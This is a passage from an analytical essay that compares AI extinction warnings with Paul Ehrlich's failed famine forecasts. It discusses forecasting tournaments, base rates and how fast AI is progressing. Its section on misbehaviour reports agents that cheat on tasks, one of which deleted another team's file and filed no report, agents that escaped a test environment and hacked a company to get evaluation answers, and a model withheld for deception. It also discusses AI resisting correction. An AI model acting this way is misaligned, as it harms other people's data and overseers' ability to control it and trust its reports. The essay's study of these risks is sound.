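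Alexander's best point is about how people choose their examples. Suppose someone argues that Russia will beat Ukraine because Russia has good tanks, when a hundred such factors matter. If the speaker went looking for facts that favour Russia, the tanks show only that Russia is ahead on at least one factor, which anyone could have guessed. If the speaker picked a factor at random, the tanks are slight evidence that Russia is ahead on many. Most people who mention Ehrlich went looking for a failure. Ehrlich's case would be informative if it had come up in an unbiased survey of warnings, but even then Alexander thinks it would count for little beside direct evidence about whether something is dangerous.

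Alexander's list of neglected dangers is hand-picked too. It refutes the claim that warnings never come true, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Alexander admits that his own side argues in much the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. Then he noticed that a hostile reader could restate it as "one thing was possible, therefore superintelligent AI is possible". He concludes that a single example can refute only someone who claims to be certain, and few people do.

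In a footnote he adds that the coffee example wasn't even a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would help start revolutions, and people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Alexander is right about the logic but somewhat unfair to the people he is criticising. Many of them are answering an appeal to authority, the claim that everyone should be frightened because eminent scientists are. They can reply that Ehrlich was also an eminent scientist, and his fears were wrong. One of Alexander's readers said the comparison with Ehrlich is really an argument against trusting experts. It has some force as that, but it doesn't address the experts' reasons.

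### Whether people raise too many alarms

The strongest reply to Alexander is that false alarms really are more common, because people and the media have reasons to produce them. Frightening stories sell newspapers. People who make false predictions rarely suffer for them, and Ehrlich continued to receive prizes. One of Alexander's readers suggested a rule that many people already follow, that threats rarely happen when those announcing them "stand to gain from you believing them".

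Narayanan and Kapoor add reasons specific to AI. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among those who work on AI safety, they say, naming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. The rule about self-interest applies to some people who warn about AI more than others. AI companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful, but Geoffrey Hinton left a job at Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI.

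If the critics are right that experts raise too many alarms, that is a reason to ignore the warnings and look at the danger directly, but not to think the danger less likely. Suppose someone who has heard no warnings puts the danger at 1 percent, and experts raise the alarm for 90 percent of real dangers and 30 percent of harmless things. Hearing the alarm should raise the estimate to about 3 percent. If experts also raise it for 90 percent of harmless things, the alarm carries no information. The estimate should then stay at 1 percent rather than fall, just as a smoke detector that goes off constantly is not evidence that the house is safe.

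Testing the claim would require a list of alarms compiled without knowing how they turned out, such as every warning of mass death on the front pages of certain newspapers in certain years. The compiler would record each warning's date, the size of the predicted disaster and how confident the forecaster was, then check what happened and whether anyone had intervened. A second list, of actual disasters, would show how many arrived without a warning. The Pessimists Archive collection can't serve as the first list because its compilers look for scares that now seem silly.

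The nearest thing to a study of failed disaster forecasts found few clear false alarms. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and judged that regulators had acted against something harmless in only four. Many of the rest were real risks or still undecided. But they started from a list of disputed cases rather than a random sample, and their findings tell us little about forecasts of civilisation's collapse.

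### Disasters that leave no witnesses

It is also difficult to use the past as evidence about extinction, because people can consult the historical record only if their species has survived, however likely its extinction was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised it in their 2005 paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which examined fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Some physicists had found it reassuring that similar collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years without destroying the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that nobody could have observed any other result, and calculated an upper limit on the risk that did not depend on humanity's survival.

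In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković uses a toy model to show how large the error can be. As an illustration, suppose that half of a thousand planets suffer a catastrophe, and that observers exist afterward on only one in ten of the planets struck. Observers will then exist on 550 planets, 50 of which have a catastrophe in their past. They would estimate the risk at about 9 percent, when it was 50 percent. They would underestimate it even more if the catastrophe were deadlier.

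Some people argue that a long history of survival may be some evidence that the risks were low. The philosopher John Leslie used the analogy of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The selection effect matters only for forecasts that nobody would be left to check if they came true. It does not help Ehrlich, because if hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have survived to record it. The absence of those famines from the record is ordinary evidence against his forecast and others like it. If people still had jobs in a given year, that would be equally good evidence against a forecast that AI would cause mass unemployment by then. A critic who counts failed predictions of famine and extinction together is therefore mixing good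 evidence with much weaker evidence.

### What forecasters did with base rates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 and 12 percent. The participants had incentives to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

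Some of the sceptical teams relied on AI's own record of failed forecasts. They wrote that AI had missed predicted dates before, that enthusiasts had always been far too optimistic about progress, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky had a history of wrong predictions. This record is a much closer reference class than Ehrlich's forecasts, but relying on it led the teams to badly underestimate the speed of progress. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

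| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Expecting little change worked much better on other topics. For example, both superforecasters and experts expected green hydrogen to become far cheaper than it did. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. But that rule can look reliable even when there is a real risk of disaster. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, someone who always predicts that it won't happen has about a three in four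 chance of a perfect record after 30 years.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress does not show that they were wrong about extinction, since AI can make that progress without causing extinction, but it is relevant to their estimates of that risk. In a survey after the tournament, they put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. The same people's AI extinction forecast without that condition was 0.225 percent. If they now think such AI is nearly certain to arrive by then, their answers imply a risk about four times as high as that unconditional forecast.

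We also can't tell from the forecasters' records who is right about the danger. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a better record might not help. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never a probability below 1 percent. With a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

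In a smaller 2023 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI to find out why the two sides disagreed. After eight weeks, the median sceptic gave a 0.12 percent chance that AI would cause, by 2100, a catastrophe humanity would never recover from. The median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance. One sceptic complained that the other side was spinning "theories that will likely have little bearing on reality" and cited Y2K. The worried group preferred the precedent of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the others thought it extraordinary that people would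 survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* made the modest argument better than most people who cite Ehrlich. The commenter said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so when one fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't an exception. Ehrlich's argument was of this kind, moving from medicine to population to food to famine. The superforecasters predicted AI progress poorly, which weakens the appeal to their judgement but not the point that long arguments are usually wrong.

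The sceptics were also far less dismissive than the people who say AI fear is another population bomb. They gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years, against 40 percent from the worried group. The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the sceptics would raise their shorter-term estimate from 0.1 to about 1 percent if independent testers found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1 percent, while the worried group put it at 25 percent.

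## Whether the reasons Ehrlich was wrong apply to AI

Ehrlich went wrong because he left out how people respond to shortages. Julian Simon argued that high metal prices draw out new supplies and substitutes, and the same is true of grain. Prices weren't the only reason the forecasts failed, since governments and foundations paid for much of the Green Revolution and birth rates fell for other reasons. But people did benefit from relieving scarcity, and it developed slowly enough to give them time to do so.

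People who warn about AI expect the danger to come from the innovation itself. The company that builds the most capable system stands to earn the most from it, while everyone bears the risk of catastrophe, and no market price goes up as that risk grows. In this respect AI is more like carbon dioxide than copper. Ehrlich lost his bet with Simon on metals, which people buy and sell. The second bet he offered Simon included carbon dioxide, which people mostly emit for free, and he would have been right about it.

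Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers can see. Customers won't keep paying for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, if it deletes their files. Developers have much less commercial reason to fix a fault that would appear only once the system was too capable to stop.

If the warnings about AI are right, there is also much less time to respond. India's wheat harvest grew by two thirds in five years, which was remarkably fast for farming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months.

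A capable AI might deliberately resist correction. A famine does not resist relief, and pests evolve resistance to pesticides without intending to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems through training and so cannot specify exactly what the systems will pursue. A superintelligent system whose goals differed even slightly from ours would then have a reason to stop people from interfering. If so, people could not rely on noticing and fixing mistakes, as they have with most dangerous technologies.

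### The optimists' reply

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of that book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume their conclusion by defining intelligence to include both predicting the world and steering it. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps predicts traffic without driving anyone's car. Reason argues that language models only predict, while the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers can inspect.

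Prediction and steering are different, but the description of agents is out of date. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Much of an agent's planning therefore comes from training too.

Reason magazine makes a more persuasive argument about complex systems. Markets, like AI, predict and steer outcomes. Nobody designed markets or fully understands them, yet they have made people richer. An AI acting in the world would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to what it does. Some of these systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting them, so even a superintelligence would often guess wrong.

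This is a good argument against the possibility of an AI that manages the world flawlessly, but wrecking things takes much less foresight than managing them. Someone could release a deadly virus without predicting how the stock market would react. Markets also restrain firms partly because firms need workers and customers, so markets would restrain AI systems less if those systems could do all the work themselves.

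Other optimists expect progress to slow before AI becomes that capable. The newsletter From the New World argues that every major research field has followed an S-curve, in which discoveries come quickly at first and then become rarer. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI and speed up research again. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

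In a simplified model, the strength of the feedback determines whether the total improvement has a limit. If each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, the total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on, which never exceeds 1.25 times the first improvement. The total grows without limit only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

A November report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides evidence to the contrary. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

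In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a more mundane explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

Even diminishing returns would not settle the matter, because an S-curve could level off at any height. Population growth has slowed too, yet the world has added nearly five billion people since *The Population Bomb*. A commenter on the Pessimists Archive essay accepted that intelligence must have limits, but asked whether AI would reach them before or after it could destroy the world.

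Optimists also expect AI to help with defence. A system that finds flaws in software can help repair them, and others could watch for new diseases or monitor other AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend, is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

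The optimists' case is strongest when it rests on slow adoption, because it then doesn't require AI progress to stall. But slow adoption mainly protects people from systems that organisations must choose to use. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool, but it can't put off a cyberattack in the same way, and organisations that are slow to adopt new tools are also slow to install defences.

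### From fast progress to catastrophe

Population grew nearly as fast as Ehrlich said it would. His mistake was to infer that this growth would cause famine, and the famines he predicted did not come as the population rose from three billion to five billion. People who warn of AI doom also infer a disaster from a trend. They expect AI to become far more capable than humans soon, and they infer that it will then kill or disempower them. If AI does become that capable, that would not by itself show that the inference is correct.

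The trend looks much stronger than it did in 2023, when Pessimists Archive denied that anyone was close to building a superhuman AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The figures measure log-perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

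AI is not necessarily improving seven times as fast overall, because the measure covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The measure therefore understates the earlier progress, which makes the recent acceleration look larger. OpenAI also used only a small amount of test data.

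gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another reason for caution. OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, so the jump may consist of delayed gains that all arrived at once. METR researchers have since tried to explain why two broader indexes of AI capability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

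AI's performance on real work also lags behind the most dramatic projections. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how long a research task AI can complete with 80 percent success inside OpenAI and Google. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those projected in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long for both.

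These are good reasons to doubt the steepest curves, but they don't show that the 2023 claim was right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and even Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology.

### Misbehaviour in current systems

The inference requires AI systems to do serious harm that their developers did not intend and cannot stop. So far there is good evidence of unintended behaviour on a much smaller scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of its safety tests, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file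 that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

The rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. But a low rate on minor tasks doesn't show that a model is safe when the stakes are high, and a model that recognised the test might behave well only during it. Frequent cheating also doesn't show that a model is trying to gain power.

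The most worrying incident happened outside such tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This falls far short of trying to take over the world, but it fits Yudkowsky's argument that a system can do harm without malice because people's rules obstruct its goal.

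OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), said the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

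The episode gives grounds for both optimism and pessimism. The tests worked, and the company gave up a product because of them, but one of the world's leading laboratories had set out to build a better model and got a more deceptive one. The episode shows that developers can catch some faults before release, but not whether they would catch a fault in a system that was good at hiding it.

Ehrlich also had real evidence of a current problem. The Indian state of Bihar suffered famine in 1966–67, and India depended on American grain. He wrongly assumed that this hunger would spread, when it was about to decline. People who warn about AI likewise need a reason to think that today's misbehaviour will grow into something much worse.

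The danger from AI depends on whether developers' control over the systems improves faster than the systems' ability to escape it. The evidence on this is partial. Anthropic research from August, mentioned by InternetUA, found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, while Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can reduce cheating a great deal. Nobody has measured this for systems much more capable than people.

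### Dates and admissions of error

Pessimists Archive says Yudkowsky will never admit he was wrong, however long the world survives, but he has at least bet on a date. The economist Bryan Caplan published the terms in January 2017 in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan, the sceptic, paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

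The bet commits Yudkowsky to less than it seems to. It amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and the terms don't require him to change his mind if he loses. Ehrlich kept his views after losing his own bet and paying Simon.

Yudkowsky's remark about whether children conceived in 2022 would live to kindergarten can be checked in the autumn of 2028. Pessimists Archive says he gave them "only" a fair chance of living that long, but "only" is the essay's word, not part of the quotation. If he meant about 50 percent, their survival will count against his forecast, though not decisively, because a forecaster who gave them a 99 percent chance would have assigned that outcome about twice the probability.

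The AI Futures Project has been much more willing to have its forecasts checked. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then scored the scenario's early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 percent on a coding test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5 percent. They also acknowledged an error in one of their original graphs.

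They have since been wrong in the other direction. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) discusses why the model was wrong and gives new forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The table lists these alongside two forecasts of catastrophe that Wennerberg quotes, one from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and one from Evan Hubinger.

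| Forecast | Forecaster | Probability | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | Likely | End of 2027 |
| AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | End of 2027 |
| Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Shlegeris | About 20% | November 2027 |
| AI kills everyone | Hubinger | Over 10% | 2036 |

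Others who take the danger seriously disagree about the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of reaching the first milestone in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. He also warns against confusing the date when AI takes over AI research with the date when people can no longer change course, or the date when everyone is dead.

The charge that AI forecasters never name a date or admit error is therefore false of this group. They revise their forecasts every few months and so could replace a failing one before it comes due, but the old forecasts stay on the record, where anyone can score them. A stronger objection is that the predictions scored so far concern AI's progress and the industry's growth, and accuracy on those may not carry over to predictions of catastrophe. Ehrlich could have predicted population growth accurately and still been wrong about famine.

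### What a quiet period proves

A forecast that gives catastrophe a low probability is hard to refute. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance in some period and another gives it 1 percent. If nothing happens, the first had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 99 percent, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the second person a 52 percent chance of being right.

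The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts, comparing each with a sceptic's forecast of 1 percent. In the last column, each period counts as a separate test of the same two probabilities.

| Chance of catastrophe per period | Belief in the sceptic after one quiet period | Quiet periods needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 31 |
| 20% | 55% | 14 |
| 50% | 66% | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |

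Ehrlich belongs in the bottom row, because he said the famines would come whatever anyone did, and one decade was enough to refute him. Hubinger belongs in the top row, where each period is a decade, so refuting him this way would take about three centuries. Critics are right that someone who makes a forecast like Hubinger's could be wrong by a factor of ten and never find out, but so could the sceptic who says 1 percent.

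The intermediate steps are easier to test. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. If such an AI arrives in 2027 and companies rely on it for several years without serious trouble, that will be strong evidence against the warning. If it doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, the capability forecast will have been too early, but that will be very little evidence about whether such an AI would be dangerous.
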